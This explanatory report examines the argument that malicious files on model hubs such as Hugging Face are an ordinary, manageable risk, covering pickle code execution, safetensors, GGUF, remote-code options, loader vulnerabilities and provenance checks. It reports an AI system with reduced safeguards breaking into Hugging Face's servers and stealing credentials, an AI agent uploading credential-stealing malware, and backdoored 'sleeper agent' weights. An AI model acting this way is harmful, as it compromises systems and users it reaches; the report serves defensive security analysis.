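# The argument that malicious files on AI model hubs are an ordinary, manageable security risk

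## How a downloaded model can run code on a computer

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download AI models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main global platform since 2019 for sharing open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) the public can download. It has grown quickly. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at around 2.1 million models in January 2026. By 26 November, the security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, was scanning 3,273,389 public model repositories. Other hubs are much smaller. Siddiq and colleagues found 192,556 repositories on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope.

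The uploaders include Nvidia, Google, Meta and the large Chinese laboratories, along with start-ups, universities and people working alone. Hugging Face's spring review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), counted 13 million users and attributed 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025 to independent developers. Many of these developers compress a laboratory's model to fit on ordinary hardware and upload the result under their own name, so a person who wants a well-known model on a laptop may well get it from a stranger. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, and presumably few people have looked closely at those.

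### What a model repository contains

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which the company's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder that can hold any kind of file. Under version control, the owner can change the files after publication, and every past version of the folder keeps its own identifier.

Weights take up most of the folder. In one example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, they total about 29 gigabytes across several files. The folder also contains a short configuration file with facts such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Running the model also requires code that specifies the arithmetic each layer performs. For established designs, that code comes with Transformers and is already on the user's machine. The library reads the configuration, builds a model of the right shape filled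 with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. A minority of repositories use a design that the library does not include, and these contain their own Python files.

A language model meant for conversation also comes with a chat template. The model only continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), but a chat program stores a conversation as a list of separate messages, each labeled with who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* defines the template as text in Jinja, a small templating language, that formats a conversation into a single sequence for the model to read. Jinja has conditions and loops, so the template is a small program, and it runs before every reply. It can add text to what the user typed. Whether it can do anything to the computer depends on the software that runs it. According to Düzgün, C++ programs for running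 models locally use a restricted template engine without Python, and the older tricks for reaching the operating system through a template do not work there.

### Why loading a pickle file runs code

While a model is in use, the computer's memory holds it as a set of linked objects: grids of numbers (tensors), tables that match names to tensors, and settings. Disks and network connections handle data only as sequences of bytes, so saving a model means converting these objects into bytes (serialization), and loading it means rebuilding the objects from the bytes (deserialization).

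Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, which became the default way to save weights in PyTorch, the software library researchers use to build most models of this kind. Pickle is appealing because it can handle a very wide range of Python objects, including types the programmer has defined. JSON, the common text format for exchanging data, can by default represent only a few basic types, such as text, numbers and lists.

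Because pickle is so general, it has to handle some objects that take extra work to restore. Python's *pickle* documentation gives the example of an object that reads through a text file and remembers its line number. An open file can't be saved as bytes, so the saved version holds only the file's name and the line number. On loading, Python has to reopen the file and read forward to that line. For cases like this, pickle lets the object's author specify a function, and its arguments, for Python to call to rebuild the object.

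A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order. The loader keeps intermediate results in a stack, which instructions can add to or take from. Whatever is on top of the stack at the end is the loaded object. *Pickle Scanning*, a Hugging Face documentation page on the format, shows a plain piece of text stored as five instructions, which give the format version, give the length of what follows, put the text on the stack, save it in case something refers to it again, and stop the loader.

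Two other kinds of instruction matter for security. One imports a function or class by name from the Python software on the user's machine. The other, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. Ordinary files routinely use both to rebuild objects, but by default the loader does not check which function a file names.

The Python documentation includes a harmless demonstration, a hand-written pickle that prints a line of text. When a program loads it, the following happens:

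1. The loader imports `system`, a standard Python function that passes a line of text to the operating system as a command, and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts the text `echo hello world` on the stack. On most computers `echo` is the command for printing words to the screen.
3. It wraps that text up as a list of arguments with one item.
4. It reaches REDUCE, takes the function and the argument off the stack, and calls one with the other. The words "hello world" appear on the screen.
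5. It puts the function's result, the number 0, on the stack and stops. The program that asked for the file receives 0.

The file did not contain a model. The printing happened as part of reading the file, so a person who opens a pickle only to see how many layers a model has will run the file's instructions, even if they never use the model. If step 2 had contained a different command, the operating system would have run that command with the user's permissions.

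A user might notice that the file returned 0 rather than a model, but Hugging Face has a variant without this clue. It starts from a normal pickle of a short message and adds a few instructions at the front. Loading the file prints an unexpected line and then returns the original message unchanged. An altered model file can work the same way, running the extra instructions first and then returning a working model.

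Pickle saves functions by name, without their code, so a file can call only functions already on the user's machine. This restriction is weak because Python includes functions such as `exec`, which runs text as a program, and a file can name `exec` and supply the text.

Pickle's ability to run code is part of its design and has long been known. The Python documentation states near the top that the module "is not secure" and that readers should never load pickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. It also shows how to write a stricter loader that accepts only functions on an approved list. Given the "hello world" file, that loader stops with an error at the import. Because the instructions in a pickle file follow a known format, software can list them without running them. Many model scanners (tools that inspect model files before anyone loads them) work this way.

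### Formats that hold only data

Weights do not need pickle's generality. They are grids of numbers with names, and a format for them can leave out functions altogether. Hugging Face designed safetensors for this purpose, as a replacement for pickle, and in March 2026 contributed it to the Linux Foundation. The safetensors documentation describes a file in three parts:

- The first 8 bytes are a single whole number, the length of the header.
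- The header is JSON text. For each tensor it gives a name, the type of number, the shape of the grid, and the positions where the tensor's data begins and ends. It may also include some free-form notes.
- The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one after another.

Suppose the header lists a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. That is 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the loader should find 8,192 bytes between the beginning and end positions. It copies or maps those bytes into memory, labels them with the tensor's name and moves on to the next entry. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. It also mentions a 100-megabyte limit on the header, which keeps a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. The loader also rejects any file whose tensors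 do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün notes, so nobody can append extra material after the weights.

GGUF serves different users, those who run language models on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. Its designers wanted everything in one file. According to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, the file begins with a header containing the letters GGUF, a version number, and counts of the tensors and settings. The settings come next, as pairs of names and values, and cover much of what a safetensors repository keeps in separate files, including the model's design, vocabulary and chat template. The rest of the file is a table of each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position, then padding, then the weights.

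A GGUF setting can be a number, a true-or-false value, a piece of text or a list of these, but not a function, and the format has no counterpart to REDUCE. The closest thing to a program in the file is the chat template, which is stored as text under its own name. GGUF is also less strict than safetensors about file length. Programs that load a GGUF file read only the parts that the header and table point to, so bytes after the last tensor don't affect the model or produce a warning.

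The Transformers library now loads safetensors weights instead of pickle whenever a repository includes them. Auditors have since reviewed the safer formats, and researchers have looked for ways to attack the programs that load them.

### Python files in the repository

Safetensors removes code from the weights file, but a model with a new design still needs new code to run. If a research group invents a new way for a model to represent word order, the weights are useless without Python code that implements it. In practice, the group puts the Python files in the repository rather than waiting for the Transformers library to add the design or asking every user to write the code from a description.

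Transformers runs those files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code` to true. The option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Once it is on, the library downloads the Python files the model needs and runs them during loading, with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection, has an equivalent option called `trust_repo`.

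Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, as an example. Its repository has a file called `configuration_deepseek.py`, which imports two standard parts of Transformers and defines a class to hold the model's settings. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code` enabled runs that file. The code in it is ordinary, but Python would have run any other code in the file too.

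Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. These shares are low, but they count repositories rather than downloads, so a prominent model like DeepSeek-R1 counts the same as an abandoned experiment. Hugging Face gained only dozens of repositories with custom code a month in late 2022, but it gained 4,898 in April 2025. Across the five hubs in the study, the repositories with custom code held 128,487 Python files, and about half of those, 67,009, could run while a model was loading.

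Unlike pickle, this route requires the user's agreement, and the code is plain text that anyone can read on the website first. Reading it once may not be enough, because the owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can change the files later, and the next download would bring the new version. Hugging Face therefore advises users to name the exact version they want when they load a custom model. Software flaws can also bypass the user's choice. OSV's *CVE 2026 4372*, an entry in a public database of such flaws, describes how a doctored configuration file could make Transformers versions before 5.3.0 run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` off.

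People who agree on how these attacks work still disagree about how to respond. Many supporters of open-weight AI see the familiar risk of running untrusted software. They argue that safe file formats, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) and checks on who published a file can handle it, a position this report calls the hygiene argument. Security vendors reply that models need dedicated scanning and monitoring tools.

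## The argument and the statements it rests on

No single document makes the whole hygiene argument. Its pieces come from software documentation, a company's comment to a US agency and that agency's report. Put together, they give four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. A malicious model harms the person who loads it by running code, as any untrusted program does.
2. Known controls (safe file formats, sandboxing and provenance checks) stop that code.
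3. These controls are cheap, and more and more software applies them by default.
4. Models therefore need neither a special class of security tools nor limits on open hubs.

Support for these claims is uneven. The maintainers of the main model software state outright that a model is a program, and they recommend the controls without promising that they always work. The claim that the controls take little effort is largely inferred from how current software behaves. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked most of what a pickle file could otherwise do, and Transformers defaults to safetensors and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. These defaults require no effort from the user, but building a good sandbox still takes time and skill. The agency advised against restricting open weights for now, mostly with other dangers in mind. Nobody in these documents states that models can do without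 dedicated security tools, so supporters of the argument have to infer that half of the conclusion.

### Models as programs

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, a file that comes with the library's source code, states the starting point most bluntly. It says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. Its advice covers all three controls.

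The maintainers prefer that people run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container, which walls a program off from the rest of the system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. Among file formats, they say safetensors "gives the most safety" but supports the least. The next safest option is PyTorch's own loading function with `weights_only` set to true, which still reads a pickle file but rejects most of the functions it might name. The maintainers describe this as secure "to our knowledge" and warn that it leaves attackers much more code to search for flaws. They write that people must never load an untrusted file with `weights_only` set to false.

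For provenance, they recommend that developers distribute weights and Python code separately, and that users find out who wrote the code and preferably check its origin or checksum. A checksum, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does the string, so a user can detect changes by comparing it with the one the publisher announced.

Under the same policy, the maintainers do not consider any of the topics in their safety advice to be vulnerabilities of PyTorch. If a researcher shows that a malicious pickle can take over a computer when loaded with `weights_only` set to false, then under this rule PyTorch has worked as designed and the mistake was the user's. (A trick that got code past the option when it was set to true would be a different matter, and the maintainers do ask for reports of real vulnerabilities.) The rule follows from treating models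 as programs, since the makers of an operating system do not treat its ability to run programs as a flaw. But it leaves users to know which formats are risky, set up the sandbox and decide whom to trust. The policy is good evidence of what a careful person should do, but it does not show how many people do it.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* repeats much of this nearly word for word, including the rule that the safety advice does not describe vulnerabilities. Where PyTorch's maintainers tell people to "prefer" a sandbox for untrusted models, llama.cpp's tell them to use one always. They do not rank formats, presumably because the program is built around GGUF. They list hash checks among the precautions for people who cannot isolate the model or who must expose it to an untrusted network. They do accept reports about the program's core code and its GGUF library, so a bug that let a malformed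 file take over the program could still count as a vulnerability.

The llama.cpp maintainers write in their policy that "there are no reliable methods to detect malicious models" and for that reason recommend a sandbox on servers that several customers share. A supporter of the hygiene argument can use this against model scanners, because if nobody can reliably spot a bad model, effort is better spent on limiting what it can reach. Still, the maintainers of both projects have no general objection to security products made for AI, since they recommend specialized tools for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

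Both policies also describe a wider danger than the first premise does. They treat a model as untrusted if its developer is unknown or used data from unknown sources. PyTorch's maintainers explain the second case in a footnote citing two papers on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. In one of them, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a hidden bad behavior that persisted through safety training. Backdoored weights like these make a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. They need no code and fit in a safetensors file like any other weights. If a backdoored coding assistant writes a security hole into a program, a sandbox around the assistant will not help once someone copies the program out. PyTorch's maintainers also advise against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model "even if runs in a sandboxed environment."

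So the policies strongly support the claim that loading a malicious model can be like running a malicious program, but not the stricter claim that running code is the only way a model can harm its user. The hygiene argument depends on something close to the stricter claim to show that safe formats and sandboxes are enough. Of its three controls, only provenance checks help much against backdoored weights, and only when the publisher is honest and knows where the training data came from.

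### What Hugging Face told the US government

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. Hugging Face replied that in most cases the risks of open-weight models "are broadly similar to any other part of a software system" and depend on context in the same way. Its footnotes for this sentence cite two web pages of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one on open-source software and one on AI.

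The sentence comes from Hugging Face's answer to a broader question about how the risks of public weights compare with those of private ones, though taken alone it can sound like a short version of the hygiene argument. Hugging Face also discussed disinformation, leaks of personal data and voice cloning, and called sexual images made without the subject's consent the most serious and pressing risk. It brought up malware as a comparison for AI systems designed for harassment or for making such images. Those systems hurt third parties, whereas a malicious pickle hurts the person who downloads it. Hugging Face did not mention pickle in the comment or advise running downloaded models in a sandbox. The only isolated environment it described was a virtual machine for researchers, meant to keep weights from leaking out.

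A few shorter passages do mention the controls. Hugging Face cited "more secure" storage formats, with a link to safetensors, as an example of what open-source developers have achieved. When NTIA asked how anyone could verify a model's weights, the company replied that it had used a simple hash to tell whether two models were the same, and that for open weights verification is "as simple as for any other large files." This reply is the comment's most direct support for the view that the controls take little effort. However, users also need to know whether the publisher is honest, and a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released.

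Hugging Face also proposed extending the software bill of materials to AI. A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, so a company can quickly find out whether it uses one that has turned out to be dangerous. For AI systems, the list would include the exact versions of the models. The proposal fits the hygiene argument well because it applies an existing security practice to models with little change. Hugging Face also suggested notifying users about models with critical vulnerabilities, as software makers do, but added that researchers still had to work out what a critical vulnerability in a model is.

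### The NTIA report and marginal risk

President Biden commissioned *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in an executive order of October 2023, and NTIA published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 comments and holding two public events. The order limited the report to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to pose one. Many models that people download from Hugging Face are far smaller.

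The agency organized its analysis around marginal risk, which it defined as the additional risk that open weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technologies. To count, a risk had to meet three conditions. NTIA did not apply them to malicious files, but anyone can:

- **The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.** Malicious files meet this condition. People who use a closed model through a website never load its files, so nobody can attack them this way.
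- **The risk is greater for these large models than for smaller models and for technology without AI.** Malicious files fail here. Code in a pickle does the same damage whatever the size of the model it comes with, and a malicious program of any other kind can do that damage too.
- **The risk comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public.** Malicious files fail again. An attacker can add code to a copy of an old model, so holding back the next one would not stop the attack.

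On this test, malicious files give the government no reason to restrict open weights, which is part of what the hygiene argument concludes. But NTIA designed the test to decide whether to restrict weights. It does not settle whether hubs should have to refuse pickle files or verify their uploaders, since such rules would leave the weights as public as before. The test also does not measure total harm. Under NTIA's definition, a risk that downloaded models share equally with other software adds no marginal risk, however large it is. The agency itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

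The report's discussion of security is mostly about the misuse of capable models, for instance to design weapons or break into computers. The malware NTIA discusses is malware that attackers might write with a model's help, and by "AI supply chain" it means the companies that build and sell AI. Hubs still have to deal with this kind of misuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. A person who downloads one of these may get exactly what the page promises, and a sandbox on that person's computer does not protect other people whom the model is used to harm.

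Two passages come closer to addressing malicious files. In the first, NTIA noted that building an application on an open-weight model could introduce unintentional security weaknesses, and judged these easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends. It drew on a comment from CISA, which had separated harms that deployers want from harms they do not, and had advised developers and deployers to reduce the unwanted ones by building in protections. A malicious file fits CISA's category of unwanted harm, since the deployer does not want the damage it does. But NTIA was writing about accidental weaknesses, and someone who hides code on purpose can study the defenses and change the file until it gets through.

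The other passage is an endnote citing a February 2024 article by the security company JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face, so someone at the agency knew of the problem. NTIA used the article to support a sentence about the value of public scrutiny and drew no conclusion from it about malicious files. So the report supports the hygiene argument only by analogy, except for the general remark that unwanted harms are easier to prevent.

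NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and keep the option of restricting some future models. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight AI to promote innovation and American influence abroad. Federal policy thus moved further from restriction than NTIA had proposed, for reasons that had little to do with the safety of downloaded files.

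### From "ordinary" to "manageable"

An ordinary risk can still do a great deal of damage, as malware in package registries does. Anyone can upload code to PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) for other programmers to install, and attackers have used both for years. PyTorch's maintainers write in their security policy, "do not run any pip installed package," presumably meaning that users shouldn't run just any package (pip is the usual tool for installing from PyPI).

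In September 2025 CISA warned that a self-replicating worm, Shai-Hulud, had compromised more than 500 npm packages. The worm searched programmers' machines for access keys and used them to publish infected versions of other packages those programmers maintained. Sandboxes and checksums were already familiar tools, but they did not prevent the outbreak. A user who checked only that a package came from its usual account would have found nothing wrong.

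Supporters of open hubs can reply that programmers did not respond by closing npm, because open-source software is worth too much. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face cited an estimate that such software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, over a thousand times its supply-side value, and offered this as a guide to the value open-weight models might bring. Supporters can add that models should be easier to protect than packages, because weights are only numbers and can be stored in a format that leaves out code, which is impossible for a package. Fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom Python files.

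This is a good reply to people who want to limit open hubs. It is weaker support for the claim that models need no special tools. Ordinary software security already includes antivirus programs, package scanners and staff who watch networks for intruders, so the ordinary response to a malicious model would seem to include scanning and monitoring too. One can still defend the narrower claim that companies do not need to buy separate security products for models, because existing products are enough once they are extended to read a few new file types. Security vendors dispute this.

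### Who gains from the argument

Hub operators have a commercial reason to prefer the hygiene argument, because their business depends on easy uploads and downloads and the argument leaves much of the work of staying safe to users. The amount of money at stake has grown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million.

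Nvidia sells the chips that many of these models run on, and Huang describes it as the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. He also mentions an open letter he wrote with other industry leaders in favor of open weights. He promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Nvidia still aimed on 4 December to complete it in the first half of 2027. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) said in October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

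These interests do not make the argument wrong, and not all of them favor playing down the risk. A hub with a reputation for malware would lose users, which gives Hugging Face a reason to pay for safety work such as safetensors. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp have limited time to deal with bug reports, so they have a motive to leave malicious models to the user. The security vendors who dispute the argument earn money when companies decide that the ordinary controls are not enough.

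## Whether safe formats, sandboxing and provenance checks work

The premises that the known controls stop malicious code, and that they are cheap and increasingly automatic, are the two of the four that can be tested against events. Researchers and criminals have attacked safe formats, sandboxing and provenance checks, and the results differ considerably.

### Safe file formats

Safetensors has the best record. In March 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it for Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants examined it over five days and found ten problems, none of which they rated as high severity.

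The main flaw the auditors found was that the loader did not check for data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second file of another type, so that two programs would read the same file as two different models. The auditors demonstrated the technique with their own report, which opens as a PDF and also unzips into four example files. Hugging Face then changed the loader to reject extra data. GGUF loaders have no such rule, and Düzgün found attackers using the space after the last tensor to store a Windows trojan.

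EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, which gives the sponsors' summary, reports that the auditors found "no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution." This is a fair description of the format. But the auditors did find a way to run code through a script supplied with the library. The script converts PyTorch files to safetensors, which requires opening the pickle. The auditors left the flaw's severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt.

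The audit lasted only a week, and EleutherAI conceded that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The auditors also wanted Hugging Face to replace the JSON header, since programs interpret ambiguous JSON differently. If a header lists the same tensor twice, one program may keep the first entry and another the last, so they load different weights. This could cause confusion, and perhaps help someone hide an altered model, but it does not run code. Hugging Face improved the documentation and kept JSON.

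The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted safetensors since April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, quotes the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer, Matt White, calling the format "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution." White works for the organization that hosts the format and gave no figures, though the Transformers library's preference for safetensors is consistent with his claim.

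In a post about its work with the cloud security company Wiz, Hugging Face said it had considered banning pickle but decided instead to scan pickle files, label suspicious ones and promote safetensors. It kept pickle because many people find it convenient and use it for tests and other low-risk work, but it did not rule out ending support later.

### Flaws in the software that loads models

PyTorch's `weights_only` option tries to make pickle files safe to open, which is harder than leaving code out of the format. The option has failed at least twice. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one case, CVE-2025-32434, a flaw disclosed in April 2025 that let a crafted file run any code with the option switched on. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

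The other flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not properly check some of the instructions in a file, or whether the file held as much data as it declared. A crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, so versions 2.6 to 2.9 had the flaw even though the option was on by default.

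Supporters of the hygiene argument can fairly reply that PyTorch's maintainers never promised that the option was free of flaws, and that anyone who accepts only safetensors files avoids both problems. That reply doesn't apply to the next group of flaws, because they lie outside the weights file.

Pluto Security found one of these, CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a configuration file bypass `trust_remote_code` in Transformers. When the library read a model's configuration file, it copied every entry into its own settings, including private ones that users were not meant to change. One private setting determines which code computes attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. If the setting's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded the Python code there and ran it. An attacker needed to add only one line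 to the configuration file, and the attack worked with any weight format.

Pluto Security gives a narrower range of affected versions than OSV does, 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and says only machines that also have an optional add-on called `kernels` are vulnerable. It counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix, and about 1.7 million of `kernels`. It argues that the add-on requirement "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because companies with expensive graphics processors and valuable passwords are the most likely to install `kernels`. That may be true, but going by those figures, the requirement must also have greatly reduced the number of exposed machines.

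Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe a similar failure in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has about 7 million downloads a month. The library looked for custom code at one point and loaded it at a later point without looking again. Three entries in the public database cover the ways to exploit the gap:

- **CVE-2026-44827.** If the user had not asked for any custom code, the check found nothing to object to. The later step turned the missing name into a file name, `None.py`, and ran that file if the repository had one.
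- **CVE-2026-45804.** The library fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. Someone who changed the repository between the two requests could slip code past the check. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, which is useless against a chosen victim. On a popular repository, though, an attacker who made and reversed the change again and again would eventually catch somebody.
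- **CVE-2026-44513.** This covers three variants. In one, the model came from one repository and the custom code from another, and the library searched only the first for code. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a folder on their own disk, and the check never ran.

Programmers have been making this mistake, checking one thing and then using a possibly different one, for decades, which supports the claim that the risk is ordinary. It gives less support to the claim that the controls stop the code, because a company that forbade `trust_remote_code` and required safetensors would have followed the standard advice and still been exposed. Pluto Security, the vendor that broke one of the controls, concludes that people should treat loading a model as running code whatever the settings. It recommends another of the standard controls, which is to load models in an isolated process with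 no important passwords and little network access.

### Sandboxing

The value of a sandbox depends on what else is inside it and where its boundaries are. Hugging Face is a hard test of sandboxing because its own servers process files that strangers upload.

Wiz's researchers used pickle files to run their own code in Hugging Face's sandboxed systems and found weaknesses in the isolation. Hugging Face wrote that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and strengthened the separation between the areas where models run and the rest of its systems.

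Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces a July 2026 break-in to a malicious dataset. The company's servers read uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses in that process, one in the handling of datasets that come with their own loading code and one in a template inside a configuration file. The intruder's code ran on a processing worker, a machine that handles uploads. From there the intruder gained control of the underlying server, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and over a weekend moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together).

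The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's service credentials. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still working out whether customer or partner data was affected. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it found its published software packages clean when it checked them. People who downloaded models that week therefore seem to have been safe. Hugging Face still advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

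An AI system carried out the whole intrusion, in many thousands of actions. Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI later identified the system as its own models, running with safeguards deliberately reduced for an evaluation. A supporter of the hygiene argument could fairly object that few attackers are this persistent. Hugging Face concluded instead that such tools make long, patient attacks easier for everyone.

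The attacker got in the way the argument's first premise describes, through untrusted content that runs as a program. The attacker could then reach keys for other systems from a worker that handled strangers' files, which is also a familiar security mistake. Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

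In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the cloud security firm Sysdig pointed out that monitoring for unusual behavior on the servers had caught the intruder. Jeremy Powell, the security chief at Sumo Logic, which sells log management software, said in the same article that the important defenses were "the unglamorous ones," among them limits on outgoing traffic, separation of networks and care with credentials. None of these defenses is specific to AI models. But monitoring is not one of the hygiene argument's three controls, and in this case it revealed that the isolation had failed.

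### Provenance checks

A checksum doesn't help if an attacker controls the page where the publisher posts it, because the attacker can replace both the file and the checksum. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file's checksum with a secret key and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Owners of Hugging Face repositories can sign each change they make, and Hugging Face advises users to look for these signatures and to use only models from sources they trust.

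A valid signature does not prove that the publisher is honest, that no one has stolen the key, or that the training data was clean. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* shows why this matters by examining a public service that Hugging Face ran to convert pickle models to safetensors. Anyone could name a public repository, and an official account, SFconvertbot, would send the converted file to the repository's owner as a proposed change. The service used the conversion script that the Trail of Bits auditors had warned about, and it opened the pickle with no restrictions.

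HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a model with hidden code, which ran inside the service. The service ran in a container, but it needed a network connection to fetch models and a password-like token to propose changes as SFconvertbot. The researchers did not take the token, but they confirmed that their code could contact an outside server and concluded that an attacker could have sent the token out the same way. The attacker could then have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the official account's name. Using a copy of the setup, the researchers also showed that an attacker could have altered the service to tamper with every model that other people later converted.

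Model owners had little reason to doubt the account. It had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. One Google model that included its change was downloaded 3.8 million times in a month. HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in that model and did not show that anyone had carried out the attack. But the attack would have passed every check of the sender's identity, and a signing key stored in the same container would have been as exposed as the token. The safe format would not have helped either if the attacker had used the service to plant backdoored weights.

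A trusted publisher can also distribute malicious code briefly. Zaban and Shani found that after a user agrees to run a repository's code, Transformers sometimes fetches a newer version of that code than the one it started with. The owner of a respected repository could add malicious code, then quickly remove it and erase the record. The library prints a warning, but many users would presumably ignore it if they knew the publisher. Naming an exact version, as Hugging Face advises, prevents this and takes only a few extra words of code, but it doesn't help if that version was already malicious.

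Criminals have mostly used cruder methods. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, which seven accounts had uploaded from September 2026. The repositories imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, it installed a program, disguised as part of Linux, that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

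That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security cautioned that downloads are not infections, and the attacker's main wallet held only about $5,000, which suggests a modest success. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the server, so a simple sandbox might not have been enough.

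A provenance check as simple as reading the account name would have given a careful user reason to stop, because none of the seven accounts belonged to Qwen2's developer. The same is true of a repository that HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes. It copied the description of a real OpenAI release almost word for word, reached the site's list of trending models and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May, so users who took popularity as a sign of safety were misled. Its malware came in a separate script that users had to run themselves, so neither safetensors nor the `trust_remote_code` setting affected it.

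### How much is left to the user

A fake Llama model from 24 November 2026 is close to a direct test of the third premise. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the security company JFrog's findings. An AI agent, working for someone JFrog could not identify, uploaded a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` that contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The agent first tried the code on its own machine and published its own secrets.

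A Hugging Face account uploaded a model with malicious code hidden in three places. The first was a set of pickle files, which PyTorch's current defaults block. The second was the chat template. Transformers blocks this route by running templates in a restricted environment, but some other server software does not. The third was a set of Python files, which run if the user enables `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model without pickle files or weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

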